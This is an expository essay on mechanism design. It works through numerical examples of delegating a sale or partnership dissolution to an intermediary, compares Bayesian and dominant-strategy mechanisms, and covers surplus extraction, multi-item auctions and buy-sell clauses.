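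An intermediary with a value below 1/2 would rather return an unsold good than keep it. His profit from a resale price $p$ is then $(\tfrac12-p)p+d(p)=-\tfrac12(p-\tfrac12)^2$, so he sets a price of 1/2 and breaks even without taking any risk. The good now reaches consumers he would not have served before.

The seller's revenue can be checked directly. Half of all intermediaries have values below 1/2. They pay 1/2 and get it back half the time, which contributes $\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=1/8$. The others pay $p-d(p)$ with $p=\theta_1$, which contributes

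$$\int_{1/2}^1\Big(p-\frac{p^2}{2}+\frac18\Big)dp=\frac7{24}.$$

The total is again 5/12. The gain over free resale comes partly at the intermediary's expense, but the consumer also benefits:

| Average payoff | Free resale | Price agreement and buyback |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.296 | 0.417 |
| Intermediary | 0.173 | 0.083 |
| Consumer | 0.012 | 0.083 |
| Total | 0.481 | 0.583 |

Most of the seller's gain over free resale comes from the buyback. Without it, the good could not come back to her once the intermediary had bought it, so it would always end up with one of the other two. Her best option would be for it to go to whoever valued it more, and her revenue would be that party's average virtual value, $2\times\tfrac23-1=1/3$. Controlling the resale price adds about 0.037 to what she earns under free resale, and the buyback adds another 0.083.

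Thereze and Vaidya also prove the result for other distributions, if consumers tend to have stronger demand than intermediaries and both distributions meet a standard regularity condition. The seller may then let the intermediary ask for more than his own value, but never more than he would ask if free to choose. In every version she must be able to observe the resale price, as in the sale with the signal.

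### What an unrestricted intermediary can take

With uniform values, free resale still leaves the seller about 71% of the optimal revenue. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that she can do far worse. The intermediary in that paper has no use for the good and no private information about the bidders, but he controls which bids reach the seller. He auctions off the exclusive right to fill in the bids she receives.

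An intermediary who wins the right to enter every bidder's bid eliminates competition in any deterministic auction the seller might run, because he enters whichever combination of bids gets the good at the lowest price. For example, in a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, he enters one bid of 1/2 and zeros for everyone else. The auction becomes a posted price, to which the intermediary adds his own margin. Liu and colleagues prove that randomizing doesn't help the seller.

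To see how large the margin can be, take a single bidder whose value is at least $x$ with probability $x^{-(1+\varepsilon)}$, for $x$ from 1 up to some very high limit. A seller who deals with her directly charges 1, always sells, and earns 1. If there is an intermediary and the seller charges $p$, he chooses a margin $r$ to maximize

$$\frac{r}{(p+r)^{1+\varepsilon}},$$

which gives $r=p/\varepsilon$. The seller's best price is still 1, but the bidder now faces a price of $1+1/\varepsilon$ and seldom buys. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the price is 11, the seller earns about 0.07 and the intermediary about 0.72. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ she earns less than 0.01 and he earns about 0.94. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, her share of the optimal revenue goes to zero.

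The example depends on a tiny chance of an enormous value. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the proof needs an upper limit of more than $11^{11}$, or about 285 billion times the lowest value. Under less extreme distributions the seller keeps a fixed share. Liu and colleagues measure this by how fast virtual values rise with values. If they rise at a rate of at least $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and the bidders' distributions are identical, a posted price guarantees her at least

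$$\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\,\alpha^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

of the optimal revenue. For $\alpha=1/2$ this is about 16%. At $\alpha=1$ the second factor becomes $1/e$, and the guarantee is about 23%. A single bidder with a uniform value is a milder case. Selling to her directly at 1/2 earns 1/4. If the seller charges an intermediary 1/2, he asks the bidder for 3/4, and the seller earns 1/8.

The intermediary in these examples knows nothing that the seller doesn't, so her loss comes entirely from his power to set the final price. If she could fix that price at 1 in the extreme example, she could charge him 1 for the good. He would always sell it and break even, and she would earn the full amount for any $\varepsilon$.

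## Where revenue and surplus are lost

The equivalence theorem assumes that types are independent, each type is a single number, payoffs are linear in that number, and values are private. If any of these assumptions fails, the best Bayesian mechanism can beat every dominant-strategy one. In the examples below, the gap between the best mechanisms of each kind ranges from half a percent to an arbitrarily large factor. Each gap is the most a principal can lose by delegating, and she sometimes loses all of it and sometimes nothing.

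### Side bets on the other party's type

Suppose two bidders each value a good at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and their values match three times in four. In a second-price auction, a bidder gains only if her value is 2 and her rival's is 1, in which case she pays 1 and gains 1. A bidder with value 2 faces such a rival one time in four, so her expected gain is 1/4, while a bidder with value 1 expects to gain nothing.

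The seller can take the 1/4 back with a side bet. She pays each bidder 1/8 if the rival reports 1 and charges her 3/8 if the rival reports 2. The average worth of this bet depends on the bidder's own value:

$$\text{value 1: }\;\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac18-\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac38=0,\qquad \text{value 2: }\;\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac18-\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac38=-\tfrac14.$$

Both types now break even on average. Revenue rises from 1.375 to 1.625, which is the entire surplus.

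*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean 1988), which builds on their 1985 paper, shows when a seller can extract all of the bidders' surplus. Each type of a bidder assigns probabilities to the other bidders' types, and these lists of probabilities form the rows of a matrix. The original condition is that this matrix has full rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The seller can then design a bet that costs each type, on average, exactly what that type would have gained from the auction.

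The bet depends only on the rival's report, so truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy. Kushnir (2013), in a sequel to the equivalence theorem that gave the probabilities above, proved that under full rank every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart with the same average payoffs and at least as much surplus. The stronger incentive standard therefore doesn't reduce the seller's revenue here. The loss comes from the stronger participation standard, which rules out the bet because a bidder with value 1 who loses to a rival with value 2 gets no good and owes 3/8.

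If the seller must satisfy both stronger standards for both bidders, she can earn at most 1.5 on average. A bidder with value 2 who faces a rival with value 1 could claim a value of 1, win the tie half the time at a price of 1, and gain 1/2 on average. The seller can therefore charge that bidder at most 1.5 for the good. For each bidder, this case arises in a quarter of auctions and lowers the seller's average revenue by 1/8.

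Under delegation, the principal can still make the intermediary bet on the agent's type, since Thereze and Vaidya allow correlated types and his constraints need to hold only on average. The agent sees the menu before she signs and would refuse a losing bet. In this example, betting on one side is enough. Let one bidder be the intermediary, and suppose the principal permits two arrangements:

- He offers the agent the good at a price of 2, which goes to the principal. If the agent buys, he pays the principal 3/8. If she declines, he takes the good and pays 7/8.
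- He takes the good himself for 2 and makes no offer.

The agent buys only if her value is 2, and then keeps no surplus. An intermediary with value 1 chooses the first arrangement and breaks even on average. An intermediary with value 2 expects the agent to buy with probability 3/4, so he would also only break even under the first arrangement and is willing to choose the second. The principal earns 1.625 and loses nothing, although the upper bound on her loss was 0.125. In the sale with the signal, by contrast, the intermediary had no use for the good, so the principal had no surplus to recover from him.

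### Objections to the bets

In theory, the slightest correlation is enough for full extraction, but the payments required grow as the correlation weakens. If the two values match 51% of the time instead of 75%, the seller has to pay each bidder about 12 when the rival's value is low and charge her about 12.50 when it is high, for a good worth at most 2. A bidder who dislikes risk, or who doesn't have 12.50, will stay away. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, credits Robert with showing that full extraction fails under either limited liability or risk aversion. Kushnir adds that full extraction also requires that bidders not collude and sellers not compete.

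The seller also needs to know the bidders' beliefs exactly. Suppose she designs the bet for a 75% chance of matching values, but the bidders think the chance is 70%. A bidder with value 1 then expects to lose 0.025 and stays out. In *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo cite their earlier work, in which slight uncertainty about beliefs could leave the best mechanism no better than a take-it-or-leave-it price.

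Economists also disagree about how often the belief condition holds. For a fixed finite number of types, almost every distribution satisfies it. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, traced this to the fact that a mixture of two distributions in such a family need not belong to the family. If a family does contain its mixtures, full extraction is the exception, provided that in at least one member a bidder's beliefs do not reveal her value. Two types with the same beliefs but different values expect the same result from every bet, so the seller cannot use bets to tell them apart. Kushnir reports that Chen and Xiong replied in 2013 that a seller can typically extract all but an arbitrarily small part of the surplus, under a different mathematical definition of "typically".

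### Fewer signals than types

Full rank requires at least as many possible signals as types. A seller who estimates beliefs from data may have to combine signals to get reliable estimates, and then the condition fails. Albert and colleagues studied this case with one buyer, a signal that becomes public after she reports, and interim participation throughout, so any gap they find comes from incentives alone.

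To take the whole surplus, the seller must always sell. Under DSIC, the payment after a given signal then cannot depend on the buyer's report, since she would make whichever report cost her least. All types therefore face the same payment schedule across signals, whereas BIC allows a different schedule for each type. If there are two signals, a type's belief is the probability she assigns to the first, and her expected payment under any one schedule is a straight-line function of that probability. DSIC thus allows full extraction only if the types' values, plotted against their beliefs, lie on a straight line. Under BIC, each type chooses the schedule with the lowest expected payment for her. The minimum of several straight lines is a concave curve, so the values may lie on any such curve.

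The following numbers give the same two revenues, 1 and 1.2, as a three-type example in their paper:

| Type | Probability | Chance of the first signal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Under BIC, the seller offers one bet that costs 3 after the first signal and 1 after the second, and another with these payments reversed. A takes the first bet and pays 1, C takes the second and pays 1, and B pays 2 on average under either. Revenue is 1.2, the full surplus. Under DSIC, any single bet that both A and C accept costs B at most 1 on average, and the seller's best option is to charge everyone 1.

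In this example, the seller must relax both DSIC and ex-post participation to earn 1.2. If she relaxes only participation, she still earns 1. If she relaxes only DSIC, to BIC, she can promise A the good for 1 after the second signal and nothing after the first, which A knows will not occur. B would gain 1/2 on average by claiming to be A, so the seller can charge B only 1.5, and revenue is 1.1. If she has to act through an intermediary who knows the signal and has no stake in the good, she loses the full 0.2 that the two relaxations add.

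With more types, the gap can become arbitrarily large. Albert and colleagues construct a case with $n$ types whose values are $2, 4, 8, \ldots, 2^n$. Each type is half as likely as the one before, except that the last two are equally likely, so the total surplus is $n+1$. The top type is certain of the first signal, and all the others are almost certain of the second. The best single bet costs $2^n$ after the first signal and 2 after the second. The top type pays her full value, which contributes 2 to average revenue, but the others pay hardly more than 2 each and together contribute less than 2. DSIC revenue therefore stays below 4, while BIC revenue is $n+1$. To earn that much, the Bayesian seller needs enormous stakes to separate types with nearly identical beliefs.

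Less contrived distributions also produce a gap between Bayesian and DSIC mechanisms. Albert and colleagues drew 100 random distributions for each number of signals, all with 30 buyer types and a correlation of 0.1. With 10 signals, the best Bayesian mechanism already earned nearly the full surplus. The best DSIC mechanism earned significantly less until there were as many signals as types.

### Secrets that are valuable without losing bets

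Most practical objections to the bets concern the buyer's losses, but the gap can be unlimited even if the buyer is never allowed to lose. *The Value of Information Concealment* (Fu, Liaw and colleagues, 2017) requires ex-post participation from both kinds of mechanism and compares a seller who hides her signal with one whose signal is public.

In one example, the signal is a string of $h$ coin tosses, and toss $k$ determines whether $3k$ or $3k+1$ is a possible value for the buyer. The probabilities are chosen so that a seller whose tosses are public cannot earn more than 1 from any price. A seller who hides the tosses asks the buyer for her value. If the report is possible given the tosses, the buyer gets the good for a third of what she reported, and otherwise there is no sale. The buyer reports truthfully because honesty leaves her with two thirds of her value, while a lie fails at least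 half the time and so leaves her with at most half on average. The seller therefore earns a third of the buyer's average value, which grows without limit as $h$ increases.

An intermediary who knew the tosses would have to offer the contracts to the buyer, who would pick the cheapest. If the intermediary has no stake in the good, the principal earns at most 1 through him. Her loss is therefore also unlimited, and it comes entirely from the incentive constraint.

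Fu and colleagues also found conditions that limit the gap. If the seller never pays the buyer and, for every signal, the buyer's virtual value never falls as her value rises, then hiding the signal at most triples revenue. Under the corresponding conditions for auctions with several bidders, the best BIC revenue is at most five times the best DSIC revenue. Both conditions are needed. The coin-toss example violates the second. In another example, the seller violates the first by paying the buyer a reward. The seller observes the buyer's exact value with a tiny probability and otherwise learns nothing, and pays the reward when the observation confirms the buyer's report. This threat of detection again raises revenue by an unlimited factor.

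The bound of five comes from comparing BIC auctions with Ronen's lookahead auction, which sells only to the highest bidder. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2022), in *Rigidity in Mechanism Design and its Applications*, note that this auction always earns at least half as much as the best dominant-strategy auction with ex-post participation. They know of no comparably simple auction for interim participation. Under interim participation, a seller can extract the full surplus if the belief condition holds, but otherwise even the best revenue may be a vanishing share of the surplus.

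### Several goods

When there are several goods, a type is a list of values, and a gap can appear even though all the values are independent. Yao (2016), in *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*, found exact formulas for the best revenue with two goods when each buyer values each good at either $a$ or $b>a$. With two buyers, and values of 1 and 2 equally likely, the results are as follows:

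| Mechanism | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Both goods sold only as a bundle | 45/16 = 2.8125 |
| Each good sold separately | 3 |
| Best under DSIC | 25/8 = 3.125 |
| Best under BIC | 51/16 = 3.1875 |

The gap is 2%. The two best mechanisms differ in only two situations. A buyer of type (1, 2) values the first good at 1 and the second at 2.

First, suppose that both buyers are (1, 2) or both are (2, 1). The DSIC mechanism gives each buyer a half chance of the good they value at 2, for a payment of 1, and leaves the other good unsold. The BIC mechanism gives each buyer a half chance of both goods, for a payment of 1.50. It collects 3 instead of 2, and since this case has probability 1/8, it adds 1/8 to expected revenue.

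Second, suppose a (2, 2) buyer meets a (1, 2) or (2, 1) buyer. She pays 4 for both goods under DSIC and 3.75 under BIC. The discount keeps her from pretending to value one of the goods at only 1. This situation arises one time in four, so the discount lowers expected revenue by 1/16, and the net gain from BIC is 1/16.

The discount is too small for DSIC, as the (2, 2) buyer's gains against each rival show:

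| Rival | Gain from honesty | Gain from claiming (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (2, 1) | 1/4 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

If she knew whether her rival was (1, 2) or (2, 1), she would claim to be the same type. DSIC requires the seller to deter both lies separately, with a discount of 1/2 against each rival. But a buyer who doesn't know her rival's type can tell only one of the two lies, and it works against only one of the two rivals, so a discount of half the size is enough.

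The same halving appears in Yao's general formula. With $n$ buyers who value each good at $a$ with probability $p$ and at $b$ otherwise, the difference between the two revenues is

$$p_2\left(\Big[a-\frac{1-p}{2p}(b-a)\Big]_+-\Big[a-\frac{1-p}{p}(b-a)\Big]_+\right).$$

Here $p_2$ is the probability that all buyers value one good at $a$ while at least two of them value the other at $b$, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces a negative number by zero. Each bracket is the profit from selling the less popular good in that situation, after subtracting the discounts needed to sell it. The two revenues are equal exactly when selling the goods separately is optimal, which requires $b$ to be at least $a(1+p)/(1-p)$, or 3 in the example. The 2% gap can also arise when buyers have more than two possible values. Yao finds the same gap when values are spread evenly over the intervals from $a$ to $a+1$ and from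 $2a$ to $2a+1$, in the limit as $a$ becomes large.

Participation constraints do not contribute to this gap. Because types are independent, the seller can adjust a buyer's payments across rival types in any DSIC mechanism, keeping their average the same, until the (1, 1) buyer gets the same payoff against every rival type. Requiring ex-post participation then does not reduce the seller's revenue.

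A principal who delegates can avoid the whole loss here. Let one buyer be the intermediary and give him these options, with all payments going to the principal:

- He claims neither good and pays nothing. The agent may buy both together for 3.
- He claims one good and pays 2.50. The agent may buy the other for 2, and he also gets that one if she declines.
- He claims both goods and pays 3.50.

The intermediary does best to claim the goods he values at 2. He pays 2.125 on average and the agent pays 1.0625, for a total of 51/16. The principal sells the less popular good only to the intermediary. Because he does not know whether the agent will want it, she can deter his lies on average.

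The gap could be larger with more goods or other distributions, but it is bounded if all values are independent. Yao (2014) proved in *An n-to-1 Bidder Reduction for Multi-item Auctions and its Applications* that BIC revenue is then at most nine times DSIC revenue, for any number of buyers and goods. The proof compares BIC revenue with the better of two DSIC mechanisms. One sells each good in a second-price auction, and the other deals with each buyer separately and lets her receive only goods for which she is the highest bidder.

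### Declining values and non-linear payoffs

The same difficulty can arise when selling several units of the same good. In an example from Gershkov and colleagues, a seller must sell two units to two bidders. Each bidder is equally likely to be of type (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3), where the numbers are her values for a first and a second unit. The highest revenue is 191/45 under BIC and 38/9 under DSIC, a difference of 1/45, or about 0.5%.

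Under the best BIC rule, a bidder facing a (1, 1) rival gets both units with probability 1/2 if she reports (1, 1) and with probability 9/20 if she reports (2, 1). Against a (2, 1) rival, she gets both units with probability 11/20 if she reports (1, 1), and always gets one unit if she reports (2, 1). Against a (5, 3) rival, she gets nothing if she reports either of these lower types.

Consider what a bidder gains, before payments, by reporting (2, 1) instead of (1, 1):

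| Rival | Bidder is (1, 1) | Bidder is (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| (2, 1) | −0.10 | +0.35 |
| (5, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −0.067 | +0.067 |

Let $c$ be the extra charge for reporting (2, 1). The (1, 1) bidder reports honestly if $c$ is at least the number in her column, and the (2, 1) bidder if $c$ is at most the number in hers. Against a (1, 1) rival, $c$ would have to be at least −0.10 and at most −0.15, which is impossible. If the conditions need to hold only on average across rivals, the slack in the second row more than offsets the shortfall in the first, so any $c$ between −0.067 and 0.067 works, and the seller chooses 0.067.

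The best DSIC rule avoids the conflict by treating (1, 1) and (2, 1) alike. Gershkov and colleagues impose interim participation on both problems, so the gap is again due to incentives. Their DSIC optimum also satisfies ex-post participation, so 1/45 is an upper bound on the loss from delegation.

The same numbers cover non-linear payoffs. Suppose that a type is a single number $y$, equal to 1, 2 or 5, and that a bidder values one unit at $y$ and two units at

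$$\frac{y^2}{6}+\frac y2+\frac43.$$

Two units are then worth 2, 3 and 8 to the three types, as before. Incentives depend only on what each outcome is worth to each type, so both revenues are unchanged. The equivalence theorem can therefore still fail with one-dimensional types if payoffs are nonlinear.

### Values that depend on the other party's information

The last assumption is private values. Gershkov and colleagues adapt an example of Maskin's in which two bidders each have a signal of 1 or 10, with equal probability. A bidder's value for the good is her own signal plus twice her rival's. If the signals differ, the good is worth 21 to the bidder with the low signal and 12 to the other, so it should go to the low one. It is worth 3 to either bidder if both signals are 1, and 30 if both are 10. Here the principal wants to maximize surplus, the average value of the good to whoever receives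 it:

| Rule | Surplus |
|---|---|
| First best | 150/8 = 18.75 |
| Best under BIC | 135/8 = 16.875 |
| Best under ex-post incentive compatibility | 132/8 = 16.5 |

The first best cannot be achieved even under Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires that a bidder's average chance of winning never fall as the bidder's signal rises. Under the first best, a bidder with a signal of 1 would win three times in four, but a bidder with a signal of 10 would win only one time in four.

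The best BIC rule gives up the least valuable sale by withholding the good when both signals are 1, which wastes only 3. Because a low report then wins less often, the rule can give the good to the low bidder with probability 3/4 when the signals differ. Both types then win with probability 3/8 on average. With interdependent values, the ex-post standard replaces DSIC, because a rival's lie changes what the good is worth. This standard excludes the BIC rule because, against a rival with a signal of 10, a low bidder wins with probability 3/4 and a high bidder with probability only 1/2. The best rule that meets the ex-post standard allocates the good by a coin toss.

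The gap between the Bayesian and the ex-post rule is 3/8, or about 2%. This gap is due to incentives rather than participation, since the coin toss can be free. The much larger gap to the first best is due to private information under either standard.

Theorem 1 assumes private values and does not cover this case, but the loss from delegation is still at most 3/8. If each type of intermediary offers a different menu, the agent learns his signal, but she will still follow any rule that satisfies the ex-post standards. The principal can in fact reach 135/8 by letting the intermediary choose between a free coin toss for the good and a second arrangement, in which he pays 4.50 and gets the good only if the agent reports a signal of 10. He is willing to choose the second when his signal is 1. The agent gets nothing under the second arrangement whatever she reports, so the result depends on her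 reporting honestly without any incentive to do so.

In this example, the rival's signal has more weight in a bidder's value than the bidder's own signal, but equivalence also fails when it has less. Gershkov and colleagues let signals be uniform between 0 and 1 and values be $x_i+\alpha x_j$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They take a continuous version of the Bayesian rule above and look for the best ex-post rule that gives every type the same average chance of winning. Surplus falls from $\tfrac38+\tfrac12\alpha$ to $\tfrac38+\tfrac{15}{32}\alpha$, so a principal who wanted to keep the bidders' payoffs the same would have to add $\alpha/32$ of her own money. A principal who only wanted the highest surplus would lose nothing, because she would award the good to the bidder with the higher signal, and that rule is already monotone in every case.

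## Trade and shared ownership with a balanced budget

The equivalence between dominant-strategy and Bayesian mechanisms can fail when payments must balance in every case, even if the theorem's other assumptions hold. Partners dividing what they own face this restriction because whatever one pays, the other receives.

### A good that nobody owns yet

As before, neither of two people owns a good, and their values for it, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The principal wants the good to go to whoever values it more, and any money one person pays must go to the other.

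Under BIC this is possible if the first person pays the second $\theta_1^2/2-\theta_2^2/2$. The payment follows a general scheme from *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. Each person pays the other the average benefit that she herself would get, given the other's report. Here the first person receives $(1-\theta_1^2)/2$ and pays $(1-\theta_2^2)/2$. Her expected payoff is then the expected total value that the two of them get from the good, minus a payment that doesn't depend on her report, so she does best by reporting honestly, which maximizes that total.

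Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, point out that under such schemes, someone who already knows her own type may expect to do worse by joining than by staying out. That doesn't happen here, because a person with value $\theta$ gives up nothing by joining and expects to gain $\theta^2/2+1/6$.

DSIC for both people rules out any such scheme. An efficient dominant-strategy mechanism must charge the winner the loser's value, plus a term that does not depend on the winner's own report. Green and Laffont proved this in 1977 for sufficiently rich sets of types. As *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* recounts, they also proved that no such mechanism balances the budget if types are rich enough. Holmstrom (1979) extended the first result to narrower sets of types. With two people,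 the payments add up to

$$\min(\theta_1,\theta_2)+h_1(\theta_2)+h_2(\theta_1),$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the extra terms. If this were always zero, the smaller value would be the sum of a function of $\theta_1$ and a function of $\theta_2$. Then $\min(0,0)+\min(1,1)$ would have to equal $\min(0,1)+\min(1,0)$, but the first sum is 1 and the second is 0.

If the first person is an intermediary and the second is the agent, only the agent's payment has to take this form. The term $h_2(\theta_1)$ in her payment is still free, and since he receives whatever she pays, the principal can choose it to make him honest on average. Thereze and Vaidya work out the menus. The intermediary picks a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the agent then has two options:

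- She gives up the good and receives a bid of $\lambda-\lambda^2/2$ from him.
- She takes the good and pays him an ask of $\lambda^2/2$.

For example, $\lambda=0.6$ gives a bid of 0.42 and an ask of 0.18. The agent takes the good if $\theta_2-\lambda^2/2$ is more than $\lambda-\lambda^2/2$, which means that her value exceeds $\lambda$. The intermediary therefore gets the good with probability $\lambda$, and his expected payoff is

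$$(1-\lambda)\frac{\lambda^2}{2}+\lambda\Big(\theta_1-\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\Big)=\lambda\theta_1-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}.$$

This is largest at $\lambda=\theta_1$, so the good goes to whoever values it more. He then gets $\theta_1^2/2$ whatever the agent does, and she gets the larger of the two values minus $\theta_1^2/2$. Both payoffs are always nonnegative. For other distributions, Thereze and Vaidya replace $\lambda^2/2$ by $\int_0^\lambda F_2(s)\,ds$, where $F_2(s)$ is the probability that the agent's value is at most $s$. They also prove that no other menus achieve efficiency with a balanced budget.

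The agent may own a share of the good beforehand, up to her average value (one half in the uniform case), with the principal owning the rest. When both values are close to 1, the bid is close to 1/2, and an agent who owned more than half would rather keep her share. The intermediary can't own any of the good, which rules out every partnership.

### Why no partnership can dissolve efficiently through one of its members

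In a partnership, the two parties own the asset in shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ that sum to one. If partner $i$ refuses to take part, they keep a share worth $r_i\theta_i$. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, asked when a centralized mechanism can give the asset to the partner who values it most while satisfying BIC, interim participation and budget balance. If all values come from the same distribution, such a mechanism always exists when the shares are equal and never exists when one partner owns the whole asset.

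In the bidding game for two equal partners with uniform values, both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder gets the asset and pays the other the difference between the bids. In equilibrium a partner with value $\theta$ bids $\theta^2/2$, so the payments are the same as those derived above for the unowned good. If the shares are unequal, a payment before the bidding compensates the larger shareholder.

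The payoff formula shows how much room there is. Under an efficient rule, a partner with value $\theta$ gets the asset with probability $\theta$, and therefore expects $U(0)+\theta^2/2$. Half the asset is worth $\theta/2$ to him. His gain from taking part,

$$U(0)+\frac{\theta^2}{2}-\frac{\theta}{2},$$

is smallest at $\theta=1/2$, so $U(0)$ must be at least $1/8$. The partner with the most reason to refuse is the one in the middle, who is as likely to buy as to sell. Adding the average of $\theta^2/2$, each partner needs $1/8+1/6=7/24$ on average, or $7/12$ for both. The asset is worth $2/3$ on average to the partner who gets it, which leaves a surplus of $1/12$.

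The same calculation for other shares gives a surplus of $\tfrac13-\tfrac12(r_1^2+r_2^2)$, which is positive as long as neither partner owns more than about 79%. Cramton and colleagues find that with uniform values this limit rises with the number of partners, to 82% for 20 and 88% for 200. Thereze and Vaidya cite a result of Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu that two partners whose values have the same distribution, whatever that distribution is, can dissolve their partnership efficiently if neither owns more than three quarters.

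Cramton and colleagues began with the American communications regulator's proposal to allocate cellular telephone licences at random among the applicants, which in effect gave each of $n$ applicants a share of $1/n$. They suggest that the applicants would do better to form a cartel and run the bidding game. A lottery followed by resale creates a single owner, who can't sell efficiently.

When the first partner makes the offer, efficiency fails for every distribution. The proof starts with an intermediary who values the asset at zero. Efficiency requires that he transfer it to any agent with a positive value. By DSIC, all these agents pay the same price. By ex-post participation, an agent who values the asset at almost nothing pays almost nothing, so the common price is at most zero. The intermediary would refuse a negative price, so he gives up his share for free.

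The payoff formula then determines what every other type gets. An intermediary with value $\theta$ receives the asset with probability $F_2(\theta)$, so he expects

$$\int_0^{\theta}F_2(s)\,ds\;\le\;\theta F_2(\theta).$$

His share is worth $r_1\theta$ to him. If $r_1$ is positive, $F_2(\theta)$ is smaller than $r_1$ for low enough values, and an intermediary with such a value refuses to take part. With equal shares and uniform values, only an intermediary with the highest possible value would take part, because $\theta^2/2$ is less than $\theta/2$ for every $\theta$ below 1.

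If the intermediary owns nothing and the agent owns the whole asset, he accepts but she may not. An intermediary with value 1 always gets the asset and has an expected payoff of $\int_0^1F_2(s)\,ds$, which equals one minus the agent's average value. His payment to her must therefore equal her average value, so an agent who values the asset more than that keeps it.

### What an offer costs when the principal can add money

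How far efficient delegation falls short depends on the shares. Suppose that the principal may add money, the shares are equal and values are uniform. For a given $\theta_1$, an efficient dominant-strategy rule leaves the agent with the larger of the two values minus some charge $h(\theta_1)$. Compared with keeping her half, her gain is

$$\max(\theta_1,\theta_2)-h(\theta_1)-\frac{\theta_2}{2}.$$

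It is smallest at $\theta_2=\theta_1$, so the charge can be at most $\theta_1/2$, which averages $1/4$. The agent keeps at least $2/3-1/4=5/12$ on average. The intermediary's participation is still interim, so he needs $7/24$ as before. Together they need $17/24$, but the asset is worth only $16/24$. A principal who delegates must therefore put in $1/24$, whereas a centralized principal had $1/12$ left over.

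The difference of $1/8$ comes entirely from the agent's right to refuse after she has seen the offer. With DSIC and only interim participation, the principal could raise the average charge from $1/4$ to $3/8$ and recover all of it. Repeating the calculation for other shares gives the following budgets, where a negative number is the subsidy the principal must provide:

| Intermediary's share | Centralized | Delegated |
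|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| 1/4 or 3/4 | +1/48 | −7/96 |
| 1/2 | +1/12 | −1/24 |

Delegation costs $r_1(1-r_1)/2$, which is largest when the shares are equal. A mediator is thus most valuable to equal partnerships, which are also the easiest to dissolve with one. In an ordinary sale, one party owns everything, so the cost is zero and efficiency requires the same subsidy with or without a mediator.

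### Buy-sell clauses

Many partnership agreements contain a clause called a Texas shootout, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. Cramton and colleagues note that the proposer will not generally name a price that reflects his own value, so the asset sometimes goes to the partner who values it less.

Suppose again that each partner owns half and that values are uniform. If the proposer puts the value of the whole asset at $m$, the other partner may buy his half or sell hers for $m/2$. She buys if her value exceeds $m$, so his expected payoff is

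$$(1-m)\frac m2+m\Big(\theta_1-\frac m2\Big)=\frac m2+m\theta_1-m^2.$$

The proposer does best with $m=\tfrac14+\tfrac12\theta_1$, which is halfway between his value and one half. A proposer who values the asset at 0.9 names 0.7, because he is more likely to end up buying than selling. A partner who values it at 0.8 then buys him out, although the proposer values it more.

The mistakes reduce the expected gain by $(\theta_1-\tfrac12)^2/8$ when the proposer has type $\theta_1$, which averages only $1/96$ across types. Efficient dissolution would gain $2/3-1/2=1/6$ over leaving each partner with half, and the shootout gains $5/32$, or about 94% of that. An unrestricted proposer would quote separate prices for buying and selling, as in Mylovanov and Tröger's example with equal shares, and his partner would refuse both half the time. The average gain would then be only $1/8$, so the clause helps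 by forcing him to quote a single price.

Thereze and Vaidya conclude that an efficient clause must separate the price for buying from the price for selling and restrict both. With equal shares and uniform values, a principal who can pay a subsidy may also keep the single price and reward the proposer for naming it honestly. If she pays him $(1-2m)^2/8$, his expected payoff becomes

$$\frac18+m\theta_1-\frac{m^2}{2},$$

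which is largest at $m=\theta_1$. He then expects $\tfrac18+\tfrac12\theta_1^2$, which is never less than the value of his half. The payment averages $1/24$, the smallest subsidy that efficient delegation allows.

### Which partner should make the offer

When the partners differ, the required subsidy depends on who proposes. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average values of the intermediary and the agent. The argument for equal shares extends directly and gives a subsidy of

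$$\mathbb E\big[\max(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big]-\mu_2-r_1\mu_1+\max_x\Big[r_1x-\int_0^xF_2(s)\,ds\Big].$$

The last term is what the principal must pay to get the intermediary's most reluctant type to take part. It is smaller when the agent's value is less predictable, because an intermediary with a low value is then more likely to keep the asset, which compensates him for his share.

For example, suppose the shares are equal, one partner's value is uniform, and the other's is the average of two independent uniform draws. Both values average one half, but the second is more often close to it. The subsidy is $1/48$ if the more predictable partner makes the offer and $1/16$ if the other one does. In the printed statement of Thereze and Vaidya's Proposition 4, which covers this comparison, the better proposer is the partner with the more dispersed value, but in its proof and the explanation beneath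 it, as in the example, it is the more predictable one.

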